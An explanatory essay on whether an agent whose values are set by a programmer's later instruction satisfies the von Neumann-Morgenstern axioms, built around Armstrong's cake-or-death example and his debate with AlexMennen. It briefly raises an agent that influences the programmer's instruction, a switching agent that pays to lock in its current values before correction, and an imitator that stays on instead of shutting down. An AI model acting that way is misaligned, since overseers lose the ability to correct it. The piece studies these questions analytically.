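# Is an agent whose utility is set by its designers an expected utility maximiser?

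## What is an expected utility maximiser, and how can designers set a utility?

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose between options whose results are uncertain. The chooser assigns a number to each possible result of an option, multiplies each number by the result's probability, adds the products, and takes the option with the highest total. An agent whose choices fit this pattern is an expected utility maximiser. Economists have used the theory to describe and predict what people do, while philosophers mostly use it to say what people ought to do. Some researchers use it to model how capable artificial agents would behave in the future.

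An agent's utilities are usually assumed to be fixed from the start. Some researchers have proposed agents whose designers build them first and tell them what to value afterwards. Such an agent values cake if the programmer says "cake" and death if the programmer says "death". Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, suggested in a 2014 exchange on the discussion forum LessWrong that this agent could still count as having a single utility function, one that depends on what the programmer says. Whether he is right depends on what a utility function is and what it takes to have one.

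### Outcomes, lotteries and utilities

An outcome is whatever the agent's preferences range over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The walker can end up wet, dry but carrying an umbrella, or dry with free hands. A coarser description would list only wet and dry. It isn't obvious how fine the description should be, and the choice matters a great deal for agents that take instructions.

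A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. If the chance of rain is 0.6, leaving the umbrella at home is a lottery with a 0.6 chance of getting wet and a 0.4 chance of walking dry and unburdened. A utility function u gives every outcome a number. The expected utility of a lottery L, with outcomes O1, O2 and so on and probabilities p1, p2 and so on, is then

EU(L) = p1·u(O1) + p2·u(O2) + ...

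Suppose getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with the umbrella 5, and staying dry without it 10. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and taking it gives 5 for certain, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes are still in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it gives 4, so the walker should leave it. Ranking the outcomes is therefore not enough to settle the choice, because it also depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between their utilities.

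Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to measure those gaps using lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates it with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The traveller chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and we adjust the odds until the traveller has no preference. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale that sets Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1.

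### The four axioms and the theorem

This procedure assumes that the traveller already evaluates lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern dropped this assumption and asked which preferences can be described as maximising expected utility. Their answer was four conditions, the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The traveller may rank Bangkok against Cardiff or call it a tie, but may not leave the two uncompared.
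- Transitivity: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then it finds C at least as good as A. A traveller who puts Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam also puts Cardiff above Amsterdam.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. For the traveller, a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam is exactly as good as Bangkok.
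- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, then mixing each with the same Z in the same proportion leaves the preference unchanged. A traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok also prefers a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam.

Each of these axioms can be disputed. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that how demanding completeness is depends on what a preference is. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, completeness holds automatically, because an agent facing two options must end up doing something. If a preference is a judgement that one thing is better, an agent may simply have no judgement. For example, many reasonable people would decline to say whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty. Continuity looks wrong to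 anyone who would refuse every gamble between death and ten dollars, although the same person would probably accept the small risk of death in crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

The French economist Maurice Allais gave the best-known counterexample to the axioms, a pair of choices that violates independence. Each choice is between two options whose payoffs depend on a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. In the second choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. One option still pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34, and the other still pays nothing on ticket 1 and $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34. Many of the same people now choose the option with the $2,500 prize. Only the payoffs on tickets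 35 to 100 have changed, and in each choice those are the same under both options, so by independence the change should make no difference. No utility function over sums of money fits both choices. *VNM Theorem*, by abramdemski, explains the axiom as meaning that swapping a better prize in for a worse one can never make a gamble worth less.

The theorem itself concerns a finite set of outcomes and an agent with preferences over all the lotteries on them, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. The agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The "only if" matters here as much as the "if". An agent that breaks one axiom has no such function over those outcomes. (Whether anyone could exploit the agent for breaking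 it is a separate matter, on which the theorem is silent.)

The function is almost unique. If u represents the agent's preferences, the functions that represent them are exactly those of the form a·u + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number. The traveller's utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1 could therefore be replaced by 1, 4 and 5, which are the original numbers multiplied by four with one added. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, since they measure the same temperatures with a different zero and a different size of degree. Because the scale is arbitrary, the theorem gives no way to compare one agent's utilities with another's. Two travellers with identical preferences over the three cities can be assigned the same utilities even if one cares far more than the other about which city they visit.

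### Representing preferences and storing numbers

The term "expected utility maximiser" describes the pattern of an agent's preferences. According to the Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory*, rational decision makers "merely act as if they maximize subjective expected utility". A machine could follow a long list of rules of the form "offered this lottery and that one, take this one", with no number for utility anywhere in its memory, and still satisfy every axiom. An observer could then work out its utility function from its choices. A program may also contain a variable named "utility" but, because of a mistake elsewhere in the code, choose in a way that no utility function over the intended outcomes represents.

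Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that representation theorems can neither establish what utilities are nor justify the rule that one should maximise them. Part of the difficulty is that an agent's preferences alone do not settle which description of the agent is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent that can be described as maximising expected utility with orderly beliefs can also be described as doing something else with disorderly ones.

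The two readings of "utility" are easy to confuse when the agent is a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in its part on rivals to expected utility, distinguishes two orders of explanation. One can start from utilities and derive what the agent should prefer, or start from preferences and derive the utilities. The theorem derives utilities from preferences. A designer who speaks of setting a machine's utility is thinking of the other order, in which someone chooses a function and the behaviour follows from it. Nothing guarantees that the function the designer chose is the one that represents the finished machine's behaviour.

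Armstrong (2015) relies on the looser reading in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, remarking in a footnote that one can formally model any decision-making agent as maximising some utility function, though perhaps a very complicated one. Allais's choosers have no utility function over money, but the remark is still consistent with the theorem if the complicated function can depend on more than money. One of the main points in dispute is how much more it can depend on before modelling agents this way becomes empty.

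### Telling an agent what to value

Designers can give an agent values directly by writing its final utility function into it before it starts. Armstrong calls this very challenging and says mistakes could have severe consequences. The alternative is to let the agent acquire its values after it is built, from its programmers, other people or its surroundings, much as children do. Armstrong calls this value selection; it is also called value learning or value loading. The designers still write a rule at the start for deriving values from evidence, and the programmers can give feedback and correct the agent as it learns.

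Dewey, in an account that LessWrong reposted from the Future of Humanity Institute's wiki, describes an agent that considers a set of candidate utility functions and a set of possible worlds. Having seen evidence e, it takes the action a that maximises

Σ over worlds w of p(w | e, a) × [ Σ over functions u of u(w) × p(C(u) | w) ]

Here p(w | e, a) is the probability that the agent is in world w, given its evidence e and the action a. C(u) stands for "u is the correct utility function", so p(C(u) | w) is the probability that u is correct if w is the actual world. The agent scores each world with every candidate utility function, weights each score by the probability that the function is correct in that world, and then averages over worlds. Armstrong adds that the machine doesn't need to store each candidate separately, as long as it can calculate or estimate the weighted sum.

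In this formula, "correct" means whatever the designers have made it mean, and it has no moral force. Value-loading agents differ from one another almost entirely in the term p(C(u) | w). Dewey gives the simplest case, an AI that trusts its programmers completely. Suppose a utility function ranks giving cake above giving death. The probability that this function is correct is 1 in a world where the programmers have said that cake is better, and 0 in a world where they have said the opposite. The programmers' statement is then the instruction that settles which function the agent is to follow.

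This probabilistic agent, a single agent that is unsure which values are right, is one of several models of value loading. Another is a series of agents, each of which uses new information to determine its successor's values, so the values change partway through. In everyday speech both are "an agent that learns what to value", but the axioms may treat them very differently.

### Cake or death

Armstrong's standard example comes from his LessWrong post *Cake, or death!*, named after an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent must either make one cake or cause three deaths. It initially gives each of two utility functions, u1 and u2, a probability of one half of being correct. The function u1 assigns one unit to each cake and no weight to anything else, and u2 counts deaths in the same way. Once the programmer says which function is correct, the question is settled.

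That leaves four combinations of what the programmer says and what the agent does:

| The programmer says | The agent does | u1 (cakes) | u2 (deaths) | Function that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cake" | makes one cake | 1 | 0 | u1 |
| "Cake" | causes three deaths | 0 | 3 | u1 |
| "Death" | makes one cake | 1 | 0 | u2 |
| "Death" | causes three deaths | 0 | 3 | u2 |

If the agent is told "cake", it bakes a cake, because u1 assigns 1 to baking and 0 to killing. If it is told "death", it kills three people, because u2 assigns 3 to that and 0 to the cake. In the original example, the agent can also choose whether to ask the programmer, which becomes important once it has a reason to prefer one answer.

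The numbers 1 and 3 rest on a convention that one cake under u1 counts for as much as one death under u2. The theorem doesn't support any such exchange rate, since each function can be rescaled separately. The convention makes no difference to an agent that has heard its instruction, but it can determine what an agent still split evenly between the two functions does. On the stated scale the three deaths are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the cake 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so an agent that had to act without asking would kill. If u2 is divided by ten, which changes nothing for an agent that cares only about deaths, the deaths are worth 0.15 and the undecided agent would bake instead. *Cake, or death!* accordingly refers to "normalised" utility functions, and Dewey lists how to add up different utility functions among the unsolved parts of the scheme.

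### What the title question asks

Asking whether this agent is an expected utility maximiser may mean asking whether any utility function represents its preferences. By the theorem, one does if and only if the preferences satisfy the four axioms over a single fixed set of outcomes.

Even if they do, the function may be an odd one. A function defined only over cakes and deaths must rank one cake above, below or level with three deaths, and that ranking can't change. The agent in the table ranks the cake above the deaths after one instruction and below them after the other. Any single function that represents the agent must therefore also take the instruction as an input, and there is reason to doubt that an instruction given beforehand is part of the outcome.

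Knowing that the machine maximises something doesn't tell a person standing next to it whether it will make a cake or kill three people. Even someone who knows its complete utility function can predict only that it will make a cake if the programmer says "cake" and kill if the programmer says "death". To predict which it will do, they also need to know what the programmer will say and, if the agent has some power over the programmer, what the agent will do to bring about one answer.

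## Can an agent that takes its values from an instruction satisfy the axioms?

The 2014 exchange began with a different kind of agent, which Armstrong called an unlosing agent in a LessWrong post. It starts with flawed or incomplete preferences and repairs them only when a choice threatens a pointless loss. He argued that an agent that avoids pointless losses makes decisions equivalent to those of an agent with a utility function, but doesn't need to have that function when it starts. AlexMennen, another LessWrong user, replied that the unlosing agent must either be equivalent to some expected utility maximiser or break at least one of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. If it is equivalent, it's unclear what the new description adds, and breaking an axiom looks like a good reason not to be such an agent.

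Armstrong answered that an agent that takes its values from an instruction is equivalent to an expected utility maximiser, but that the function it maximises "is not determined ahead of time". AlexMennen objected that an agent which could end up maximising either of two functions isn't an expected utility maximiser, and gave an example in which such an agent violates the independence axiom. Armstrong then gave the cake-or-death agent as an example of value loading. He wrote that one could see this agent as choosing between two utilities, or as having a single utility function that distinguishes otherwise identical universes by what the programmer says in them.

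AlexMennen and Armstrong are both right, but about different agents. The agent's utility function depends on the options available to it in AlexMennen's example, and on something a person said in Armstrong's reply.

### AlexMennen's example

The example has three outcomes, X, Y and Z, and two utility functions, u and v. The function u ranks X above Y, and v ranks Y above X. AlexMennen left the outcomes abstract and gave no numbers, but concrete outcomes and numbers make the example easier to follow. Let X be a chocolate cake, Y a lemon cake and Z no cake.

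| Outcome | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| X (chocolate cake) | 1 | 0 |
| Y (lemon cake) | 0 | 1 |
| Z (no cake) | 0 | 0 |

The agent may face either of two choices. In the plain choice, it picks a chocolate cake or a lemon cake. In the coin-toss choice, it picks the chocolate gamble, which gives it a chocolate cake on heads, or the lemon gamble, which gives it a lemon cake on heads. Both gambles give it nothing on tails.

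Suppose the agent uses u for the plain choice and v for the coin-toss choice. In the plain choice, it takes the chocolate cake because chocolate has a utility of 1 under u and lemon has 0. In the coin-toss choice, the chocolate gamble has an expected utility under v of ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0, and the lemon gamble has ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, so the agent takes the lemon gamble.

This breaks independence. The two gambles mix each cake with the same thing (no cake) in the same proportion, so an agent that prefers the chocolate cake to the lemon cake should also prefer the chocolate gamble to the lemon gamble. No other function over the three outcomes can repair this. Call the candidate w. To fit the plain choice, it needs

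w(X) > w(Y)

and to fit the coin-toss choice it needs

½w(X) + ½w(Z) < ½w(Y) + ½w(Z).

Subtracting ½w(Z) from both sides of the second line and doubling gives w(X) < w(Y), which contradicts the first line. The value of Z cancels, so the contradiction doesn't depend on u and v both giving no cake a utility of 0.

Allais's choosers make the same kind of reversal. In AlexMennen's example, too, only independence is in question, because the agent decides in both choices and has no circular preferences. *On The Independence Axiom* describes the other three axioms as relatively uncontroversial and independence as the one that gives expected utility theory its structure.

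The violation also makes the agent unable to keep to its own plans. Suppose someone tosses the coin first, and the agent picks a cake only if it lands heads. Before the toss, the agent is in effect choosing between the two gambles, so it uses v and plans to pick lemon. Once the coin has landed heads, it faces the plain choice, uses u and picks chocolate. (This assumes that the agent treats a gamble in two stages as equal to a one-stage gamble with the same final probabilities. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, lists that condition as a separate axiom called reduction.)

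The theorem alone doesn't settle whether AlexMennen was right to suggest that this is a good reason not to be such an agent. *There are no coherence theorems* distinguishes results like the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which need no substantive assumptions, from money-pump arguments, which aim to show that an agent that violates an axiom will pay for nothing. Money-pump arguments need substantive assumptions, and those may be false. AlexMennen's example proves that the agent doesn't maximise expected utility over the three outcomes, but proving that the agent is making a mistake would take a further argument.

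### Maximising neither u nor v

AlexMennen also gave a more general reason to think that an agent with two possible functions isn't an expected utility maximiser. An agent that always maximises a particular function does better by that function than an agent that sometimes maximises another function. This is true, as the example shows. The agent gives up half a unit of u when it takes the lemon gamble and a whole unit of v when it takes the chocolate cake, so it maximises neither u nor v.

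But u and v aren't the only possible utility functions. A walker who takes an umbrella on wet days and leaves it at home on dry ones neither maximises nor minimises the time spent holding it. A single function that gives high values to carrying an umbrella in the rain and to going without one in dry weather fits everything the walker does.

The theorem is about the agent's choices, not its code, so a program could consult u on Monday and v on Tuesday while its choices on both days fit a third function that it doesn't store anywhere. In AlexMennen's example, no third function over the three outcomes fits the agent's choices, because they break one of the axioms. The agent's use of two functions would not be enough to rule out a third.

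### The combined utility function

Armstrong's reply points to a third function of this kind. He didn't write it out in the exchange, but it takes only one line. Suppose the programmer says either "chocolate", to select u, or "lemon", to select v. Let I_u be 1 if the programmer said "chocolate" and 0 otherwise, and let I_v be 1 if the programmer said "lemon" and 0 otherwise. Exactly one of them is 1. The combined utility function is

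U = I_u·u + I_v·v

After "chocolate", U equals 1·u + 0·v, which is u. After "lemon" it equals v. Since U needs to know what the programmer said, the outcomes have to include it, and the three outcomes become six:

| | Programmer said "chocolate" | Programmer said "lemon" |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate cake | 1 | 0 |
| Lemon cake | 0 | 1 |
| No cake | 0 | 0 |

If the programmer says "chocolate" before the plain choice and "lemon" before the coin-toss choice, an agent that maximises the expected value of U takes the chocolate cake and then the lemon gamble, as AlexMennen's agent did. But this time the agent breaks no axiom. Independence connects a choice between two outcomes with a choice between gambles that contain those same two outcomes. Here the outcomes differ, because the plain choice is between cakes after "chocolate" and the gambles contain cakes after "lemon".

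Testing independence properly requires keeping the instruction the same across both choices. After "chocolate", the agent scores the chocolate cake at 1 and the lemon cake at 0, and the chocolate gamble at ½ and the lemon gamble at 0. After "lemon", the chocolate and lemon scores swap, so the agent prefers the lemon cake and the lemon gamble. Under either instruction, its preference between the gambles matches its preference between the cakes.

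The agent satisfies all four axioms because it ranks every lottery over the six outcomes by the expected value of one function, and by the theorem any agent that does so satisfies them.

Independence still rules out some choices for this agent. Suppose a coin toss decides what the programmer will say, and the agent has to pick a cake beforehand. On heads, the programmer says "chocolate" and the agent gets the cake it picked. On tails, the programmer says "lemon" and there is no cake. Picking chocolate has an expected U of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, and picking lemon has 0. What happens on tails is the same whichever cake the agent picks, so it shouldn't affect the choice. An agent that picked lemon because the programmer might say "lemon" would therefore break independence, even with the instruction written into the outcomes.

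This also shows that Armstrong gave two different answers. His first was that the function isn't determined ahead of time. But U is, because the designers can write down all six numbers in the table before the programmer speaks, and only the column that will apply is still unknown. AlexMennen's objection was to an agent that could end up maximising any of several functions, whereas an agent built around U maximises U both before and after the instruction. The second answer is therefore the better defence for value loading, and it works by dropping the claim that the function is undetermined.

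The construction also works with more than two instructions. With ten possible instructions and three cake outcomes, there are thirty combined outcomes and ten indicator terms. Infinitely many possible instructions require more care. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* explains that an agent which also maximises expected utility over lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes must have a bounded utility function, one whose values stay between two fixed limits.

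Suppose the programmer's instruction is a number that sets how much utility each cake is worth. The number is 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛ and so on. Each possible instruction adds 1 to the expected utility of making one cake, so the total is infinite. The total for making two cakes is also infinite, so the agent can't use expected utility to prefer two cakes to one. The problem arises even if the agent can make at most two cakes, in which case every utility function the programmer could select is bounded. To avoid this, the designers need one upper and one lower limit on utility that hold for every instruction.

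### When the options select the function

Armstrong's reply works because the programmer's statement is an event in the world, separate from the options on offer. In AlexMennen's example, the agent's utility function depends on which of the two choices it faces, so adding the instruction to the outcomes doesn't help. Suppose the programmer says only "chocolate". AlexMennen's agent still takes the chocolate cake in the plain choice and the lemon gamble in the coin-toss choice. Both choices now involve only outcomes from the "chocolate" column, so the agent still violates independence.

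An observer could easily mistake one agent for the other. If the programmer always says "chocolate" before a plain choice and "lemon" before a coin-toss choice, the two agents behave identically. They act differently only when the programmer changes which instruction comes before which choice.

| Programmer says | Choice | Agent that follows the instruction | Agent that follows the options |
|---|---|---|---|
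| "Chocolate" | Plain | Chocolate cake | Chocolate cake |
| "Chocolate" | Coin toss | Chocolate gamble | Lemon gamble |
| "Lemon" | Plain | Lemon cake | Chocolate cake |
| "Lemon" | Coin toss | Lemon gamble | Lemon gamble |

So whether the agent satisfies the axioms can depend on what it would do in situations that never come up.

An agent whose preferences depend on the options it is offered might be made to satisfy the axioms by including the list of options in each outcome, but similar redescriptions work for any agent. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* constructs a utility function for any policy by assigning 1 to the action the policy takes after each history and 0 to the others. Whether there is more reason to include the programmer's words in an outcome than the list of options is a separate dispute.

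In a companion post, *Model of unlosing agents*, Armstrong (2014) set out a model to prove that unlosing agents can exist. He and AlexMennen continued their argument under that post. AlexMennen replied that the existence of such agents had never been in doubt, only whether they would satisfy the axioms. Armstrong asked whether the axioms are supposed to cover every decision the agent might face or only those it actually does face, and he saw no need to assume that they cover every possible one.

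If only actual decisions count, even the agent that follows the options satisfies the axioms, as long as it never meets both the plain choice and the coin-toss choice. In Armstrong's own, stricter model, an agent can't make a choice that would leave no utility function compatible with everything it has chosen so far. An agent that has taken the chocolate cake over the lemon cake can't then take the lemon gamble, because no function over the three outcomes fits both choices. If the same agent had met the coin-toss choice first, it could have taken the lemon gamble, but it would then have had to take the lemon cake afterwards. The order of the choices here determines which utility function the agent ends up with. Its actual choices never violate independence, although its dispositions before it has chosen anything still can.

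The two came closest to agreeing when Armstrong said that a forward-looking unlosing agent could resolve its circular preferences at the start instead of waiting for them to cause trouble. AlexMennen replied, "Then it would be VNM-rational", meaning that it would satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Similarly, an agent that maximises U has its preferences under every possible instruction in place before it starts. AlexMennen's comments under the companion post don't return to the programmer, so they leave the clearest case for Armstrong's side unanswered.

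In the same discussion, Armstrong told another commenter, Wei Dai, that an unlosing agent might be interesting for value loading because its values needn't be specified as a collection of explicit utility functions. It could start from some other system that turns into explicit utility functions as it receives more morally relevant information. To write down the combined function U, however, the designers need u and v, or at least a rule that produces a function for every possible instruction. If they don't have such a rule yet, they can't build an agent around U, which leaves only Armstrong's first answer, that the function isn't determined ahead of time.

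### The combined agent and the switching agent

Armstrong presented "choosing between two utilities" and "having a single utility function" as two ways of seeing one agent, but they can also describe two different machines. A combined agent maximises the expected value of U from the start. A switching agent ranks everything by u until the programmer gives an instruction, and by v afterwards if the programmer asks for that. The two machines can choose very differently before the instruction, but they choose alike after it.

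Suppose both machines start on Monday and the programmer will speak on Tuesday. The programmer will say "chocolate" with probability 0.1 and "lemon" with probability 0.9, and nothing the machines do can change these odds. On Monday each machine has to order a cake, and it can't change the order later.

The combined agent gives the chocolate cake an expected utility of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 and the lemon cake 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so it orders lemon. The switching agent still ranks everything by u, which gives the chocolate cake 1 and the lemon cake 0 whatever the programmer says later, so it orders chocolate. It would do so even if it were certain that the programmer would say "lemon" and that it would consider the chocolate cake worthless by Tuesday afternoon.

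The machines also differ on whether to wait. Suppose they can pay a fee, which reduces utility by the same amount under u and v, to delay the order until the programmer has spoken. The combined agent would then order the right cake under either instruction and get a utility of 1 before the fee. Ordering lemon on Monday gives it 0.9, so it will pay up to 0.1 to wait. If the switching agent waits, it will order chocolate only if the programmer says "chocolate", so on Monday it values waiting at 0.1 and ordering at once at 1. If the order would otherwise be delayed, the switching agent would pay up to 0.9 to place it before the programmer spoke.

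Armstrong's 2015 paper on value selection is about this sort of conflict between learning future values and following current ones. The switching agent has the conflict on Monday even though it cannot influence what the programmer will say. The combined agent avoids this conflict, at least in this example, because on Monday it already scores each cake by what the programmer will say on Tuesday.

The switching agent satisfies the axioms on each day taken separately. Its utility function is u on Monday and, if the programmer has said "lemon", v on Tuesday. But no single function over the six outcomes fits its choices on both days. Suppose it knows that the programmer will say "lemon". On Monday it prefers a chocolate cake after "lemon" to a lemon cake after "lemon", and on Tuesday it prefers the lemon cake. The ranking reverses even though the outcomes already include the instruction. For one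 function to fit both days, the outcomes would also have to include the time of the choice. Armstrong's suggestion that the programmer's words distinguish otherwise identical universes therefore covers the combined agent but not the switching agent.

The reversal can leave the agent worse off. Suppose the programmer is certain to say "lemon", a lemon cake is already on order, and each change to the order loses 0.2 units of utility under either function. The combined agent leaves the order alone, but a switching agent that doesn't look ahead changes it to chocolate on Monday and back to lemon on Tuesday, losing 0.4 units for the same cake. A switching agent that does look ahead foresees that Monday's change will be undone, so it becomes willing to accept an extra loss on Monday for an order that nobody, including itself, can change.

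In the discussion with Armstrong, Wei Dai remarked that value loading seems compatible with updateless decision theory, and asked what advantage a value-loading unlosing agent would have over a value loader built on that theory. Roughly, an updateless agent picks the best overall plan for responding to whatever it may learn, and then follows it. The combined agent can work this way. On Monday, if it is free to wait, its best plan is to order chocolate if the programmer says "chocolate" and lemon if the programmer says "lemon", and on Tuesday it has no reason to deviate. The switching agent's best plan on Monday is to order chocolate whatever the programmer says, but it will abandon that plan as soon as the programmer says "lemon". Both agents then order lemon, so someone who first observes them on Tuesday afternoon can't tell from their orders which one the designers built.

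## Is a utility that depends on what was said still a utility over outcomes?

In the cake-or-death example, the combined utility function values one cake at 1 if the programmer said "cake" and at 0 if the programmer said "death". This is possible only if "cake, after the programmer said 'cake'" and "cake, after the programmer said 'death'" are different outcomes.

Armstrong wrote that the programmer's words distinguish otherwise identical universes, so he treated those universes as different outcomes. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem allows this because it holds for any finite set of outcomes, and whoever applies it chooses the set. But it also allows outcomes that differ only in the hour, the weather or the agent's last move. If any difference can count, then any behaviour, even a rock's, maximises some utility function, and Armstrong's claim about the instructed agent is true of everything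 else too.

### How every behaviour can maximise something

Suppose a traveller would rather be in Oakland than San Francisco, in San Jose than Oakland, and in San Francisco than San Jose. The usual argument against such circular preferences is that the traveller will pay for one taxi after another and end up back in San Francisco with less money. This argument works only if San Francisco at the end is the same outcome as San Francisco at the start. As a commenter on LessWrong pointed out, the preferences are no longer circular if utility can depend on the time. A traveller who pays for every ride maximises a utility function that ranks Oakland highest in the first hour, San Jose in the second and San Francisco in the third, and then repeats.

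The same move rescues the switching agent, once each outcome records the day on which the agent chose.

In an early draft of his paper on agents that learn their values, Dewey explained that any agent can be written as what he later called an observation-utility maximiser. Such an agent assigns utilities to whole histories of its actions and observations, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Dewey had shown that agents which maximise a reward signal share a characteristic pattern of behaviour, and he wanted a similar result for observation-utility maximisers. He explained that this was impossible because every agent belongs to that class.

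The proof takes an arbitrary agent A, which is just a rule that gives a next action for every history so far. For a complete history h, let

U_A(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one A would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise.

U_A is 1 if the agent copies A at every step and 0 otherwise, so an agent that maximises U_A does exactly what A does. AlexMennen's agent, which picks its utility function based on its options, violates independence over the three cake outcomes. It still maximises a function of this kind, because the histories record that it took the chocolate cake in the plain choice and the lemon gamble in the coin-toss choice.

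The version of this utility function in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, gives a utility of 1 for each step on which the agent acts as A would. A commenter objected that such an agent might depart from A to get more utility later. For example, if A switches itself off on the third day, an imitator could give up one day's utility to stay on, and then gain 1 a day by imitating A again. Shah replied that he had assumed the agent never stops. Dewey's version works whether or not the agent can stop, because a single departure from A loses all the utility.

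### The dispute over Dewey's construction

Tyler (2011) posted a link to Dewey's paper and its abstract on an online discussion group that April, and commenters on LessWrong later argued over what the construction showed. One commenter used it to defend talk of human utility functions, arguing that any computable agent has a utility function because another computer can simulate the agent, use the simulation to assign utilities to the possible actions, and take the action with the highest utility. The commenter counted anything that does this as a utility maximiser.

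A second commenter called the result the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the story of a man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. The imitator has to run a copy of A to find the action worth 1. It then labels the action A chose and performs it. The labelling doesn't affect which action the imitator performs, and an observer can't use the function to predict A's behaviour, because calculating the function requires knowing what A will do. The first commenter replied that the labelling step is what makes the machine a utility maximiser, so it is relevant to a proof about utility maximisers.

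The first commenter is right about the definition, since the theorem concerns the existence of a function, and U_A exists. The second is right that U_A gives no information about A. But this complaint doesn't apply to the combined utility function, because its designers can write it down before watching the machine act. If the machine then bakes a cake after "death" when it could have caused three deaths, the function doesn't describe the machine, whereas U_A would fit anything A did.

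### Coherence without goals

Shah used the construction against an argument about advanced AI. The argument is that people won't be able to find exploitable mistakes in a machine much more intelligent than they are, so the machine will look to them like an expected utility maximiser, and expected utility maximisers are dangerous because they pursue their goals so effectively. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates Shah's reply in two premises: all behaviour maximises some utility function, and some behaviour isn't goal-directed. It follows that maximising a utility function doesn't make an agent goal-directed.

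One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Some utility function ranks its twitching highest, and nobody can exploit the robot through a series of bad trades, because it isn't trying to keep anything. Shah relied on an intuitive sense of "goal-directed" and didn't formally define it. He also noted that most of the axioms concern probabilities. In a world without chance, they require only that the agent's preferences be transitive, and it would be strange if transitivity alone showed that a machine was dangerous.

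*Comment on Coherence arguments* accepts that the argument is technically sound but says that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues for such a connection. It also treats the twitching robot sympathetically, as a creature that might care about whole histories. Similarly, a passenger who pays an airline for a trip that ends where it began might have wanted exactly that trip. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) finds Shah broadly correct but the issue more complex than he makes it. Ngo later added that he was no longer confident in the two definitions he had used, though he stood by the overall argument.

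Another reply to Shah is that if people train a machine by grading the later results of its actions, the training will penalise paths that run in circles, so the machine is unlikely to end up preferring such paths. Another commenter answered that this is a good argument, but that it supplies the extra premise Shah had said was missing, that the machine's preferences are about results. Shah thinks people will probably build goal-directed agents, but he objects to deriving that from the theorem alone.

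The instructed agent's designers have already given it u and v, which are about cakes and deaths, and it plans for whichever applies, so it doesn't need the theorem to give it goals. But Armstrong needs a reason to count the programmer's words as part of the outcome without also counting everything else. Shah agreed with one critic that calling a system an expected utility maximiser has content if we know what the system would do in situations that never arise. Designers can often find this out about a program. They could run one copy after "cake" and another after "death", offer each a range of gambles, and check whether its choices obey the independence axiom. But they would have to decide what counts as an outcome first, because that decision can change the result.

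### When may outcomes be distinguished?

Philosophers have discussed this problem in human preferences. John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) describes a man called Maurice who can visit Rome, go mountaineering or stay at home. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But if he has to choose between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly.

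Maurice's preferences seem circular. He can deny that they are by distinguishing staying home after turning down Rome from staying home after turning down mountaineering. His preferences then form a non-circular ranking, which from best to worst is home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering.

Broome argues against a view he calls moderate Humeanism, after David Hume. On this view, no preference is irrational by itself, and reason only rules out preferences that are inconsistent with one another. If Maurice may distinguish outcomes however he likes, so may everyone else, and the demand for consistency rules out nothing. To limit this, Broome proposes that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Otherwise, reason requires indifference between them. Broome calls these requirements rational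 requirements of indifference. They restrict individual preferences, which moderate Humeans say reason never does.

*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defends the moderate Humean. It argues that standard decision theory assumes a description of the problem that already captures everything relevant to the agent, but doesn't address whether that description is legitimate. A moderate Humean can then require consistency relative to the agent's own description. For a machine, the question of whether the description is legitimate falls to its designers, who decide what its description of the world contains.

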